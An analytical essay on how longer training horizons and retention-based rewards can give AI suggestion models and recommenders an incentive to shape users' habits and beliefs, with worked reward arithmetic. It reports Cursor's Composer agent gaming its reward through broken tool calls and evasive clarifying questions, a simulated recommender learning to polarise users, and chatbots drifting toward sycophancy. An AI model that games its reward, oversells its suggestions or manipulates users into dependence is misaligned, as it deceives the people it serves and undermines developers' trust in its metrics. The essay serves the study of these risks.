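A company could test the premise directly by randomly assigning users to two suggestion policies. One might show a suggestion at every pause, and the other only suggestions likely to be accepted. After some weeks, both groups would switch to the same policy. Both would then have the same model and the same rules for showing suggestions, so any remaining difference in acceptance would have to come from the earlier weeks.

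Google has run this experiment on search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe trials in which two groups saw different selections of ads, usually for about three months, and then both saw the same selection. The groups' willingness to click still differed in this final period. The researchers had found it "basically impossible" to isolate such changes by modelling an ordinary comparison, because the changes were much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different ads.

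To avoid waiting for the final period, the researchers added a group whose members changed every day, so each member saw the new ads for only one day. They compared this group with people who had been seeing the new ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so a difference in clicks reflected what the long-term group had learned. Users' willingness to click changed most at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level.

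So the premise holds for ads, since the ads people have seen change how they respond to later ones. The main cause seems to be warranted trust. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the changes to the quality of the ads that people had previously viewed or clicked. Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search because of these findings. Users of coding tools may not learn as reliably. Someone who clicks on a poor ad sees the disappointing page at once, while a flaw in accepted code may take weeks to surface, and the user may never trace it back to the suggestion.

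A version for suggestion models would need a few changes. Both groups should start the second period with the same new tasks, so that code they accepted earlier doesn't affect the prompts. The analysis should also report how many people left each group, since a policy that drives sceptics away would otherwise appear to make users more accepting. The first period has to be long enough for early enthusiasm to fade. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe this novelty effect in online experiments and the opposite pattern, where engagement grows as people get used to a product.

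Acceptance rates alone still wouldn't separate trust from carelessness, so the second period should also test whether users catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a suitable test for people who approve an agent's actions, in which some proposals contain a serious mistake and are blocked before they can do harm. If one group accepts more suggestions overall but catches just as many planted errors, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Offering equally good solutions in different styles would then show whether that group's taste in style had changed.

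The test needs few people by a large company's standards. In the invented example, users who checked less accepted 22% of bad suggestions instead of 10%. With one planted error per person, about 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller change, from 10% to 13%, would take about 1,800 people per group.

A non-exhaustive search found no published experiment of this kind on a coding or writing assistant. Microsoft ran a partly similar randomised trial of more than 200 engineers, but it compared three weeks with Copilot to three weeks without it (DX, *Findings from Microsoft’s 3-week study on Copilot use*). *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews chatbot trials that lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and psychological dependence.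 According to that paper, private companies own most of the data on long-term use, so a company may have run the crossover experiment without publishing it.

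## How a longer horizon turns later acceptances into reward

Suppose suggestions to programmers, like Google's search ads, change how people respond to later ones. A model can then raise its average reward by making better suggestions to users as they are, or by making users more willing to accept them. Whether training rewards the change in users depends on one term in a derivative.

### The two parts of the gradient

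Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, express the average reward per step in a form that fits suggestions well:

J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a)

Here s is the user state (a full account would also include the code) and a is a suggestion. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a to a user in state s, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for that suggestion. The factor d(s) is the share of suggestions that go to users in state s once the policy has run long enough for these shares to settle.

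Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises J. Since π and d both depend on the parameters, the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) r(s, a) + Σₛ ∇d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a)

The sum with ∇π, the direct part, covers the effect of changing the model's suggestions while the mix of user states stays the same. The sum with ∇d, the user-state part, covers the effect of changes in that mix.

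The parts can conflict, as in this invented example of a user who is either careful or accepting. While careful, the user accepts a plain suggestion with probability 0.40. The user accepts a habit-forming suggestion, perhaps one of many short completions that get the user used to pressing Tab, with a probability of only 0.30, but it makes the user accepting. An accepting user accepts any suggestion with probability 0.60. With the Cursor rewards, a suggestion accepted with probability p is worth p − 0.25, so the plain suggestion is worth 0.15 and the habit-forming one 0.05 while the user is careful, and any suggestion is worth 0.35 once the user is accepting.

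Suppose the habit fades, so that after each suggestion an accepting user has a 50% chance of becoming careful again. If half of the model's current suggestions to careful users are habit-forming, careful and accepting users each receive half of all suggestions. The average reward is 0.10 from careful users and 0.35 from accepting ones, so J is 0.225.

Raising the habit-forming share from 50% to 51% increases J by about 0.00075. The direct part is negative, because one more suggestion in a hundred to careful users earns 0.05 instead of 0.15, which lowers J by 0.0005. But the share of suggestions that go to accepting users also rises by about half a percentage point. Each suggestion that shifts to them earns 0.25 more, which adds about 0.00125.

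Per-suggestion training credits each suggestion with r(s, a) alone, so it follows only the direct part. It would phase out the habit-forming suggestions and end with J at 0.15, although making them to every careful user would give a J of 0.25.

Session training includes the user-state part without anyone having to measure d. Sutton and colleagues prove that the full gradient also equals

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

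where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of a suggestion, meaning its own reward plus all later rewards, each measured against the average. The derivative of d has disappeared because Q already contains the effect on later users. In the example, an accepting user brings in 0.25 more than a careful one on the next suggestion, and after that both are equally likely to be accepting. A habit-forming suggestion therefore loses 0.10 now and gains 0.25 later. Half of all suggestions go to careful users, so one percentage point more of them adds 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.00075, the same figure as before. An algorithm that simply credits each suggestion with the rewards that followed it will, on average, move in this direction.

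The same split applies to supervised models whose data react to them, such as a filter trained on acceptance logs. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) shows that repeated training on fresh data follows only the direct part. In one of the paper's examples, this training settles on a parameter value twice as large as the best one. The paper's method estimates the part that retraining misses by comparing how the data shifted between earlier versions of the model. Applied to a suggestion filter, this method would reward the filter for changing users in ways that make them easier to predict.

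Releasing a new version every two hours, as Cursor does, doesn't give the model credit for changing its users either. It only keeps the training up to date with the users the model has now. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls adapting to current data "learning" and changing the data "steering". Retraining can end at what the paper calls a stable point, where the model is the best one for the users it has shaped and the current data contains no evidence that another model would do better.

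### When influence starts to pay

To see how the horizon matters, suppose the habit never fades. The model can make only plain suggestions, or it can start with a habit-forming one:

| Horizon | Plain suggestions only | Habit-forming suggestion first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.45 |

Influence yields less total reward than plain suggestions at a horizon of 1 and more from 2 onwards. With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, the totals are 0.15/(1 − γ) for plain suggestions and 0.05 + 0.35γ/(1 − γ) for influence, so influence yields more when γ is above 1/3.

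Most influence is presumably less reliable than this. If a habit-forming suggestion changes the user only 5% of the time, it still reduces immediate reward by 0.10, but the expected gain on each later suggestion falls from 0.20 to 0.01. Ten later suggestions are then needed to offset the loss, so influence yields more total reward from a horizon of 12, or when γ is above 10/11. In a session of known length, the best policy keeps making habit-forming suggestions until the user changes or only 11 suggestions remain.

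At γ = 0.99, the value in Meta's text-completion experiments, the later steps have a combined weight of 99. With that weight, a suggestion that gives up the same amount of immediate reward to influence the user raises expected total reward if the influence works about once in 200 attempts.

When an accepting user can become careful again, the suggestion that works 5% of the time increases total reward only if the habit of accepting lasts for more than ten suggestions on average. Otherwise, it reduces total reward at every horizon.

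### When the person's own standards change

The calculation so far treats every acceptance as equally good. Carroll and colleagues question this with a framework they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The standard version in reinforcement learning has states, actions, transition probabilities and one reward function. Their version adds a set of cognitive states, each with its own reward function. An action can move the person from one cognitive state to another, and the person may then judge the same action differently.

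One way to decide whose judgement counts is the "real-time reward" objective, which scores each action by the person's reward function at that moment and adds up the scores. Recommenders trained on clicks over many steps roughly optimize this objective, and so would a suggestion model trained on a session's acceptances.

In this framework, influence means changing how the person's reward function is likely to develop, and an incentive to influence exists only if every optimal policy changes it. For the user whose habit never fades, the reliable habit-forming suggestion creates such an incentive at a horizon of 2. The 5% version doesn't create one at a horizon of 11, because plain suggestions do equally well there.

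Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. He gives the system 10 points for each step in which it leaves him alone and −100 for showing him conspiracy content. But one exposure makes him a believer, and he then gives 100 points for more such content and −100 for being left alone. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 points and influencing him earns 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and influencing him earns 100, and the gap grows with each further step.

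The same numbers fit a second story. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but once she has started exercising, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but approve of what happens to Diana, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, they show Bob is better off as a believer only if the two Bobs' points are comparable and can be added together, which philosophers dispute. They also construct a case in which the person prefers to be left alone both before the influence, by 5 points to 0, and after it, by 25 to 20. The real-time sum still favours influence at every step but the last, because the influenced person gives higher scores to everything.

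A suggestion model could face much the same situation. A user may prefer code they have read and understood, even if they don't usually check it. But each acceptance earns a reward of 0.75 whether or not they check, and they accept more often when they don't.

### What Carroll and colleagues prove

Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. It applies to a finite, deterministic system with two reward functions. The system starts with one, can reach the other only through a particular influence action, and can never go back. The remaining condition is that some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the influence than any policy can earn without it.

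The proof works because getting the person to change takes a fixed number of steps and so loses only a limited amount of reward. The extra reward afterwards keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds that loss. The reliable, permanent version of the two-state example fits the theorem if we count expected rewards, which average 0.35 per step after the influence and 0.15 without it.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, or whether real users yield more reward after being influenced. It also doesn't cover effects that are uncertain or wear off. The two-state example shows that the conclusion can still hold when the effect is uncertain, since influence that works 5% of the time still leads to more total reward if enough steps remain. Fading is a more serious problem, because a habit that disappears too quickly never yields enough extra reward to make up for the reward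 lost in creating it.

Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns a reward that shrinks a little with every step. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence is the better choice at horizons from 6 to 15, but not at 16. Something similar could happen if a suggestion model gained users' trust and its later suggestions then disappointed them. A longer horizon can therefore also remove an incentive, as it does with clickbait that gets clicks now and loses trust later.

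According to Carroll and colleagues, a longer horizon has two main effects on influence that is rewarded through later acceptances. First, influence that was already possible, but took too long to make up for the reward it gave up, can become worthwhile, as in the two-state example. Second, the model can learn more kinds of influence, because a model trained in episodes of five steps can never carry out influence that takes ten.

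The second effect works slightly differently for suggestion models in live use, because users keep working after the training horizon ends. A model trained with a horizon of 1 can still make ten habit-forming suggestions in a row and change the user, but training gives it no credit for the later results of that influence.

### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard algorithm would learn this kind of influence, which they call "user tampering", by itself. They call tampering learnable if the system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's interests or opinions. A system exploits tampering if it would have learned different behaviour had its recommendations not affected those opinions.

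In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect the response to the next recommendation, which determines the reward for that step. The earliest reward that a recommendation can affect by changing the user's opinions therefore comes one step later, and training with a horizon of 1 leaves that reward out.

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. It gets a reward of 1 for every click, and the discount factor γ is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other sources.

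Kasirzadeh and Evans modelled one way to influence users. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users, while centrists don't change. This rule follows studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, though Kasirzadeh and Evans call it greatly simplified.

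Tampering increases total clicks under these rules. If each opposing article raised the strong left user's click rate by a tenth, seven of them would take it from 40% to the maximum. Those seven would get about 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing articles after them about 17, for a total of about 18. Thirty left-wing articles without tampering would get 12.

The recommender observed only how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked, not anyone's opinions. Even so, it learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although few of them got clicks, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not try to polarise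 centrists. It used the same strategy with types of user that were absent from training.

The experiment shows that a learner can discover from clicks alone how to influence users, and can accept lower rewards for several steps to do so. It is no evidence of whether real readers respond this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the users' reactions. They also didn't run the same learner with γ = 0, which would have isolated the effect of the horizon. With γ = 0, the learner would have had no incentive to show right-wing articles to someone it had identified as left-wing, since left-wing articles were more likely to get a click.

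Kasirzadeh and Evans report that a simple rule earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with the one that had the best click rate. They take this to mean that the learner preferred tampering even though a safer policy was available. The comparison is imperfect because the random phase would show a left-wing user about three right-wing articles, which would accidentally polarise them somewhat.

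In a follow-up thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage them to shift users' political beliefs, so influence was the developer's goal. Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded only clicks, which is closer to training a suggestion model on acceptance.

A suggestion model could have enough information to use a similar strategy, since even Copilot's old filter took the user's last response into account. But making 30 recommendations from three sources is a far smaller problem than writing code for thousands of programmers.

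### Why a model may not learn the influence that pays

Longer horizons make credit noisier because each suggestion gets credit for many later responses that it didn't affect. In the two-state example with a permanent habit and a 5% success rate, one habit-forming suggestion raises the return of a 12-suggestion session by only 0.01 on average, while the standard deviation of that return is about 1.7. Comparing sessions with and without the habit-forming suggestion would require almost half a million of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

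Longer sessions make this effect easier to detect, because the benefit of a permanent habit grows faster than the noise. Over 100 suggestions, the average gain grows to 0.89, and about 660 sessions of each kind would be enough to detect it. For an effect that lasts only a few suggestions, a longer horizon would mostly add noise.

Large companies have enough data even for the harder comparison, which involves about 11 million suggestions. At Cursor's volume of requests, collecting them would take less than a day if one request in ten led to a suggestion. But a real training process has to pick out one weak tendency while thousands of others also affect the return, rather than compare two labelled kinds of session.

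The choice of algorithm matters too. Sutton and colleagues note that REINFORCE, which credits actions with the rewards that followed them, learns much more slowly than methods that also learn a value function, which forecasts future reward from the current state. A forecast based only on the code wouldn't reflect a change in the user's habits. A forecast that also used the user's recent acceptances could be higher for users who accept more, and training could then credit a habit-forming suggestion soon after the user changed. Using a value function to reduce noise could therefore also make influence easier to learn.

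A model also has to influence users before training can reward it for doing so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that developers can observe how a model changes its data only after they deploy it, and that small adjustments may never lead to the best model. Suppose a habit forms only after ten suggestions in a row that encourage it. If each suggestion has an independent one-in-ten chance of encouraging the habit, the chance that any given ten all do is one in ten billion.

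Gradual influence is easier for an algorithm to learn because each step earns some reward by itself. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users changed a little with each opposing article. The researchers also chose a simple form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, because it provably approaches the best policy. They avoided the neural-network version common in industry because it might have settled on harmless behaviour even if tampering earned more reward. Their choice was sensible for showing that the incentive exists, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what commercial systems learn.

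The last limit is the length of a session. The acceptance rate for GitHub Copilot suggestions rose by 3.2 percentage points from users' first three months to their next three. Suppose, generously, that the whole rise came from influence, that every suggestion contributed equally, and that users saw 20 suggestions per working day. Each suggestion would then have raised later acceptance by less than 0.003 percentage points. Over the next 100 suggestions, that would add less than 0.003 to the reward, compared with the 0.10 lost by making a habit-forming suggestion in the example.

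At that rate, it would take almost 4,000 later suggestions, or about nine months of work, to make up for the reward lost on this one. Session training would still reward influence that lost no reward, or that took effect within an hour. To reward influence that is slower and loses more at first, a developer would have to use a measure that covers months, such as whether the user renews a subscription.

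## Retention and other delayed measures

A renewed subscription comes weeks later than an accepted suggestion and reflects everything the user saw in the meantime. Long delays often go together with credit that spans several suggestions, but a measure can have either one without the other. For example, when three suggestions are shown within a minute, the session return credits the first with the results of the other two after almost no delay.

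*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking model at Pinterest, where users save images called Pins to their own collections. The model predicts whether a user will save a Pin and then either see it again in their collection that day or click on it there within a week. The delay is long, but the measure is narrow, because a recommendation gets credit for a later visit only if the user returns to that Pin. In a two-month test with 24 million users, clicks on recently saved Pins rose by 1.18% and the number of active users by 0.1%.

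| Measure | When the result is known | What gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Within seconds | One suggestion |
| Survival of an edit | After minutes or weeks | One edit |
| Second visit to a saved Pin | Within a week | One recommendation |
| Session return | At the end of the session | Each suggestion, for all later responses in the session |
| Renewed subscription | After a month or more | Everything the user saw |

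When a suggestion affects how a user handles later suggestions, a reward captures that influence only if it credits the earlier suggestion with the later outcomes. Waiting longer to measure doesn't change this. Suppose one suggestion makes a programmer less careful, and a faulty edit suggested an hour later survives as a result. A survival measure that credits each edit separately gives the faulty edit a reward it doesn't deserve, but gives the earlier suggestion no credit for that edit's survival. A reward for renewal credits both suggestions with whatever followed.

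### Cursor's training of Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it with the method first used for Tab. Each cycle takes about five hours and includes tests before the next release. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3% faster.

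When Cursor trained Composer, it at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor then began to count broken calls as failures.

In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward. Without the change, the share would have dropped steeply.

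An invented scoring rule shows how training with a short horizon can fail to separate useful questions from evasive ones. Suppose an edit earns 1 if it survives and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of surviving is worth −0.2, so asking is better. If the user's answer would raise that chance to 70%, the question leads to an edit worth 0.4. If the answer wouldn't help, the question only delays the edit worth −0.2. Training that credits only the current response scores both questions 0. Training that also counted the next response would score the useful question higher, at least if the evasive one didn't make the user give up. A short horizon therefore also has drawbacks, and a developer may have good reasons to extend it.

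Cursor plans to learn from longer feedback loops. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of most edits, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. The user would then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, so feedback would be less frequent but clearer.

Training an agent on a single verdict for hours of work lengthens the horizon if steps are counted as the agent's own actions, but not necessarily if they are counted as user responses. If the user sees only the finished work and each verdict counts only for that work, training doesn't reward the agent for making the user more lenient next time.

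### When survival reflects quality

An edit can survive because it is good or because nobody noticed that it is bad. Suppose 80% of an agent's edits are good, and users keep all the good edits and catch half of the bad ones. Then 90% of edits survive. A relative increase of 2.28%, the size of Cursor's gain, would bring this to about 92%. That could happen if the share of bad edits fell from 20% to 16%, or if users caught 40% of the bad edits instead of 50%.

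Cursor compared the new version with the old one, so a better model is the more likely explanation for the higher survival. If users in general were checking less, survival would have risen for the old version too. Without a better model, the new version would have had to make its users less careful or make mistakes that were harder to see. The drop in dissatisfied messages doesn't rule out either possibility, because users don't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

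Survival is better evidence of quality when errors can be found without the user's attention, for instance through a failed test, a colleague's review or a crash. A longer delay gives more time for errors to be found in these ways, but it also adds noise, because programmers rewrite good code when requirements change, and bad code can last for years if nobody runs it.

When a model is rewarded for each edit separately, a careless user mainly makes the training data worse, because bad edits get good marks and the model learns less about how to avoid them. Earlier suggestions get no reward for having made the user careless, but they do when the reward includes retention.

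### Reinforcement learning on return visits

Retention contains very little information about any single suggestion. Suppose 90% of users renew each month, and a better model would raise this to 92%. A one-month comparison of the two models would need about 3,200 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each user sees 400 suggestions a month and all contribute equally to the increase, one suggestion changes the chance of renewal by 0.005 percentage points. Detecting a change that small by changing a single suggestion per user would take more than 500 million users per group.

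Developers of recommender systems have worked on the same problem for longer. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) points out that supervised learning and bandits treat every visit as coming from a new user. Reinforcement learning can treat a person's visits as a single sequence and maximise the number of recommendations that person accepts over time.

The video app Kuaishou trains directly on return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that decides how much weight to give the predictions of eight other models, which predict outcomes such as watch time, likes and comments. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. The model learns to shorten the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. This time is the main training signal,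 and the model receives it only with the last request of a session.

To credit earlier requests, Cai and colleagues apply the discount once per session, so every request in a session gets full credit for the next return and slightly less for each return after that. With a discount factor of 0.95 per request, the first of 50 requests would get only 8% of that credit for the next return.

In a simulation, a basic version of the method with γ = 0 still credited the whole session with the user's next return, so it looked well beyond the current recommendation. Raising γ to 0.9 added later returns and shortened the average gap between visits from 2.00 to 1.96 days. The full method, with several additions to reduce noise, shortened it to 1.89 days.

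A live test compared the new system with one that tuned the same weights by trial and error. After about 100 days, the number of times people opened the app settled at 0.45% above the comparison group's, and the number of daily users at 0.2% above. The new system also rewarded watch time and interactions, so these gains can't be attributed to rewarding retention alone.

The advantage grew for most of those 100 days. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept improving, but the curve would look similar if users had gradually formed a habit of opening the app. Switching both groups to the same system afterwards, as Google did with its ads, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

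### A bonus at the end of the session

Reinforcement learning over months needs a lot of data. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) proposes Short Horizon Policy Iteration, which trains on short sessions and adds an estimate of what happens afterwards.

The motivating example is an online shop. A model trained on single sessions learns to show whatever the customer needs right now and makes a sale every time. But customers never discover the rest of the range, so they come back less often. A model that sometimes shows them something new may sell less today but more over the month.

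The method uses logs from the existing system to estimate a function V(x), the total future reward to expect from a user in state x if that system stays in place. To keep the estimates consistent from one step to the next, training adjusts V until V(x) is as close as possible to r + γV(x′), where r is the reward at the current step and x′ is the next state.

The new model then trains on k steps at a time, with k long enough to cover a session. Each action gets the score

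rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(xₜ₊ₖ) − V(xₜ)

The rewards come from the session itself, and V(xₜ₊ₖ) is the bonus for the user's state at the end of the session. The last term is the same whatever the model suggests, so it doesn't affect which suggestion scores best. If V is always zero, this is ordinary training on sessions, and if k is also 1, it is a contextual bandit.

The bonus can reward influence that a session is too short to reward. In the earlier example, a plain suggestion to a careful user is worth 0.15 and a habit-forming one 0.05. The habit-forming one also has a 5% chance of making the user permanently accepting, after which every suggestion is worth 0.35. A session has ten suggestions, but the developer estimates V over the next 100 suggestions, without discounting. V is then 15 for a careful user and 35 for an accepting one.

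| | Rewards in the session | Expected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain suggestions | 1.50 | 15.00 | 16.50 |
| One habit-forming suggestion, then nine plain ones | 1.49 | 16.00 | 17.49 |

Without the bonus, the habit-forming suggestion scores 0.01 less than the alternative, because nine later suggestions are too few to make up for its lower immediate reward. With the bonus, it scores 0.99 more. Even a learner with a horizon of 1 would choose it if the bonus came after every suggestion, since 0.05 + 16 is more than 0.15 + 15. Mazoure and colleagues make the general point that if V comes from the best possible policy, even a myopic bandit that maximises the reward plus the bonus will find that policy.

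A developer can't rule out long-term influence just by checking that k or γ is small, because the reward itself may contain a forecast of future outcomes.

This can happen even if nobody has observed any influence. Some users in the logs accept suggestions for reasons of their own, and V will be higher for them if the state includes something like their recent acceptance rate. Training then rewards the new model for suggestions that move other users towards that state within a session. It would do so even if the forecast is wrong about the users being influenced. For example, people with high acceptance rates may stay because they write routine code that the model handles well, in which case getting a careful programmer to press Tab more often won't make that programmer stay.

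Mazoure and colleagues tested their method on data from a subscription service, with 120,000 interactions by 10,000 users. They fitted a simulator to the data and scored each method by how likely users were to renew. Their method averaged −0.29, compared with −0.69 for the existing system, −1.02 for a standard reinforcement learning method and −1.53 for a contextual bandit. They left live deployment for later work. They assumed that users' preferences stay fixed, although recommendations could affect which sessions users started.

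### Learned stand-ins for retention

Another solution is to reward early behaviour that predicts retention. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that comes before a Pinterest user goes from at most one active day a week to at least three. Saving Pins and following chains of related Pins predicted this change. Light browsing across many topics also seemed to predict it, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for how much each user had seen.

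The reward Wang and colleagues built from this gives a recommended Pin credit for later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same session, with less credit for later steps. It shortens the delay from weeks to minutes but still counts activity across the rest of the session. An ordinary ranking model can learn to predict this reward, so the system favours Pins that lead to more activity without having to plan. Pinterest uses the reward in its home feed, search, related Pins and notifications, and Wang and colleagues report that both engagement and retention improved in live tests. They note that the link between long sessions and quick returns is observational. Someone who saves ten Pins and soon returns may already have been keen on Pinterest.

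Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, let a model work out the reward for each step. They took pairs of user histories, each 100 recommendations long, and a program marked the one with the better record of long sessions or frequent visits. A reward model then learned to give every step a number, such that the history with the higher total was more likely to be the preferred one:

P(history 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

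Here R₀ and R₁ are the sums of the step rewards in the two histories. The resulting reward is available at every step but derives from trends over 100 steps, so it can be high for a recommendation that tends to come before heavier use, whether or not the recommendation caused that use. On logged data, PrefRec beat the best of seven other methods by 21% on session length, 55% on visit frequency and 30% on a mix of the two. There was no live test.

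### Retention in chatbots

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI assistant on the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji users can attach to a reply. They chose it partly because it correlated with retention. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

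The strongest version got 28% more hearts in live use. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Training rewarded each reply only for its own predicted reaction, so the horizon was one reply. Saying goodbye more often is a poor way to keep users, so a signal that predicts retention in existing conversations can stop predicting it once a model is trained to increase that signal.

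Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, include user retention in the reward for Ash, a mental health chatbot. A value model takes the conversation up to and including a possible reply and predicts 39 outcomes, including whether the user will agree, gain an insight or complain in the next few messages, and whether the user will return within one, three or seven days. A weighted sum of 26 of these predictions ranks the possible replies, and the chatbot is trained to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The chatbot chooses one reply at a time, but the score used to train it includes predictions about the next week, much like the end-of-session bonus with k = 1.

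In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users per group, the share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned within a week by 2.60. Total time in conversation didn't change significantly. Users expressed more positive emotion, reported more insights, and agreed with the chatbot more often.

That last result matters for suggestion models because agreeing with a chatbot's advice is the closest thing in this study to accepting a suggestion. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention achieved by rewarding the full mix of 26 signals. Rewarding predicted return visits alone achieved only about half of that gain. The predictions of return barely differed between possible replies, so they provided little basis for favoring one reply over another in training.

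The policy trained for agreement also led simulated users to write shorter messages and mention less distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as users disclosing less rather than feeling better, and treat it as a case of sycophancy, in which a chatbot pleases users at the expense of helping them. The 95% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a simulated user and a second model's prediction of retention. Zhu and colleagues also compared simulated with real results for 43 pairs of chatbot versions. The two agreed on the direction of the change in 65% of them, which could be chance.

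Other companies use longer-term engagement without training on it directly. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains social chatbots one reply at a time and compares versions by user engagement over a week.

### Useful tools and tools people depend on

The best argument for retention is that it captures harms that acceptance misses. The total under the Cursor rewards goes up when sceptics leave, but a reward for retention goes down. It can also penalise constant interruptions, and code that looks fine at first but causes trouble two weeks later. Google decided to show fewer ads on mobile search based on measurements of such delayed reactions. Higher retention doesn't have to mean taking up more of people's time, since users in the Ash test came back more often without spending more time in conversation.

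But people also keep using tools they have come to depend on. One programmer may renew because the tool saves an hour a day, and another because half the project is now code they never read and couldn't maintain alone. Both renewals earn the same reward, and training credits the suggestions that led to each. Rewarding retention can even penalise help that leaves users no longer needing the tool. A programmer who learns a library well from the suggestions may cancel, and someone whose mental health improves may stop talking to a chatbot.

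Retention also works as a penalty only if dissatisfied users can leave. Many programmers use the tool their employer pays for, and a company may renew because switching thousands of people would be expensive. Such a renewal is weak evidence that the suggestions were good.

A developer could test which kind of retention a change has produced by having users from both groups of a trial do some tasks without the tool. If the group with higher retention does as well as the other group, and catches as many planted errors when the tool is back, dependence is a less likely explanation. If it does worse, the extra renewals may partly reflect lost skill. In either case, a reward based only on renewal would reinforce the suggestions that led to the extra renewals.

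## Influence that pays within a single suggestion

Some influence is rewarded immediately. The case for myopic training assumes that influence is rewarded only later, as it is with the habit-forming suggestion.

Suppose a model can make a suggestion look more certain than it is, perhaps by leaving out a comment that warns of an unhandled case. A user accepts a plain suggestion with probability 0.40 and this oversold one with probability 0.45. Whether or not the user accepts the oversold suggestion, they soon notice the missing warning, are disappointed, and accept each later suggestion with probability 0.30. With the Cursor rewards, the expected reward is 0.15 for the plain suggestion, 0.20 for the oversold one, and 0.05 for any suggestion to a disappointed user.

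| Horizon | Plain suggestions only | Oversold suggestion first | Plain, with only the last one oversold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Opening with an oversold suggestion earns more reward than plain suggestions at a horizon of 1, but less at horizons of 2 or more. Per-suggestion training would therefore teach the model to oversell. If users' disappointment never fades, the average reward in live use then drops from 0.15 to 0.05, and the training does not penalize the suggestions that caused the drop.

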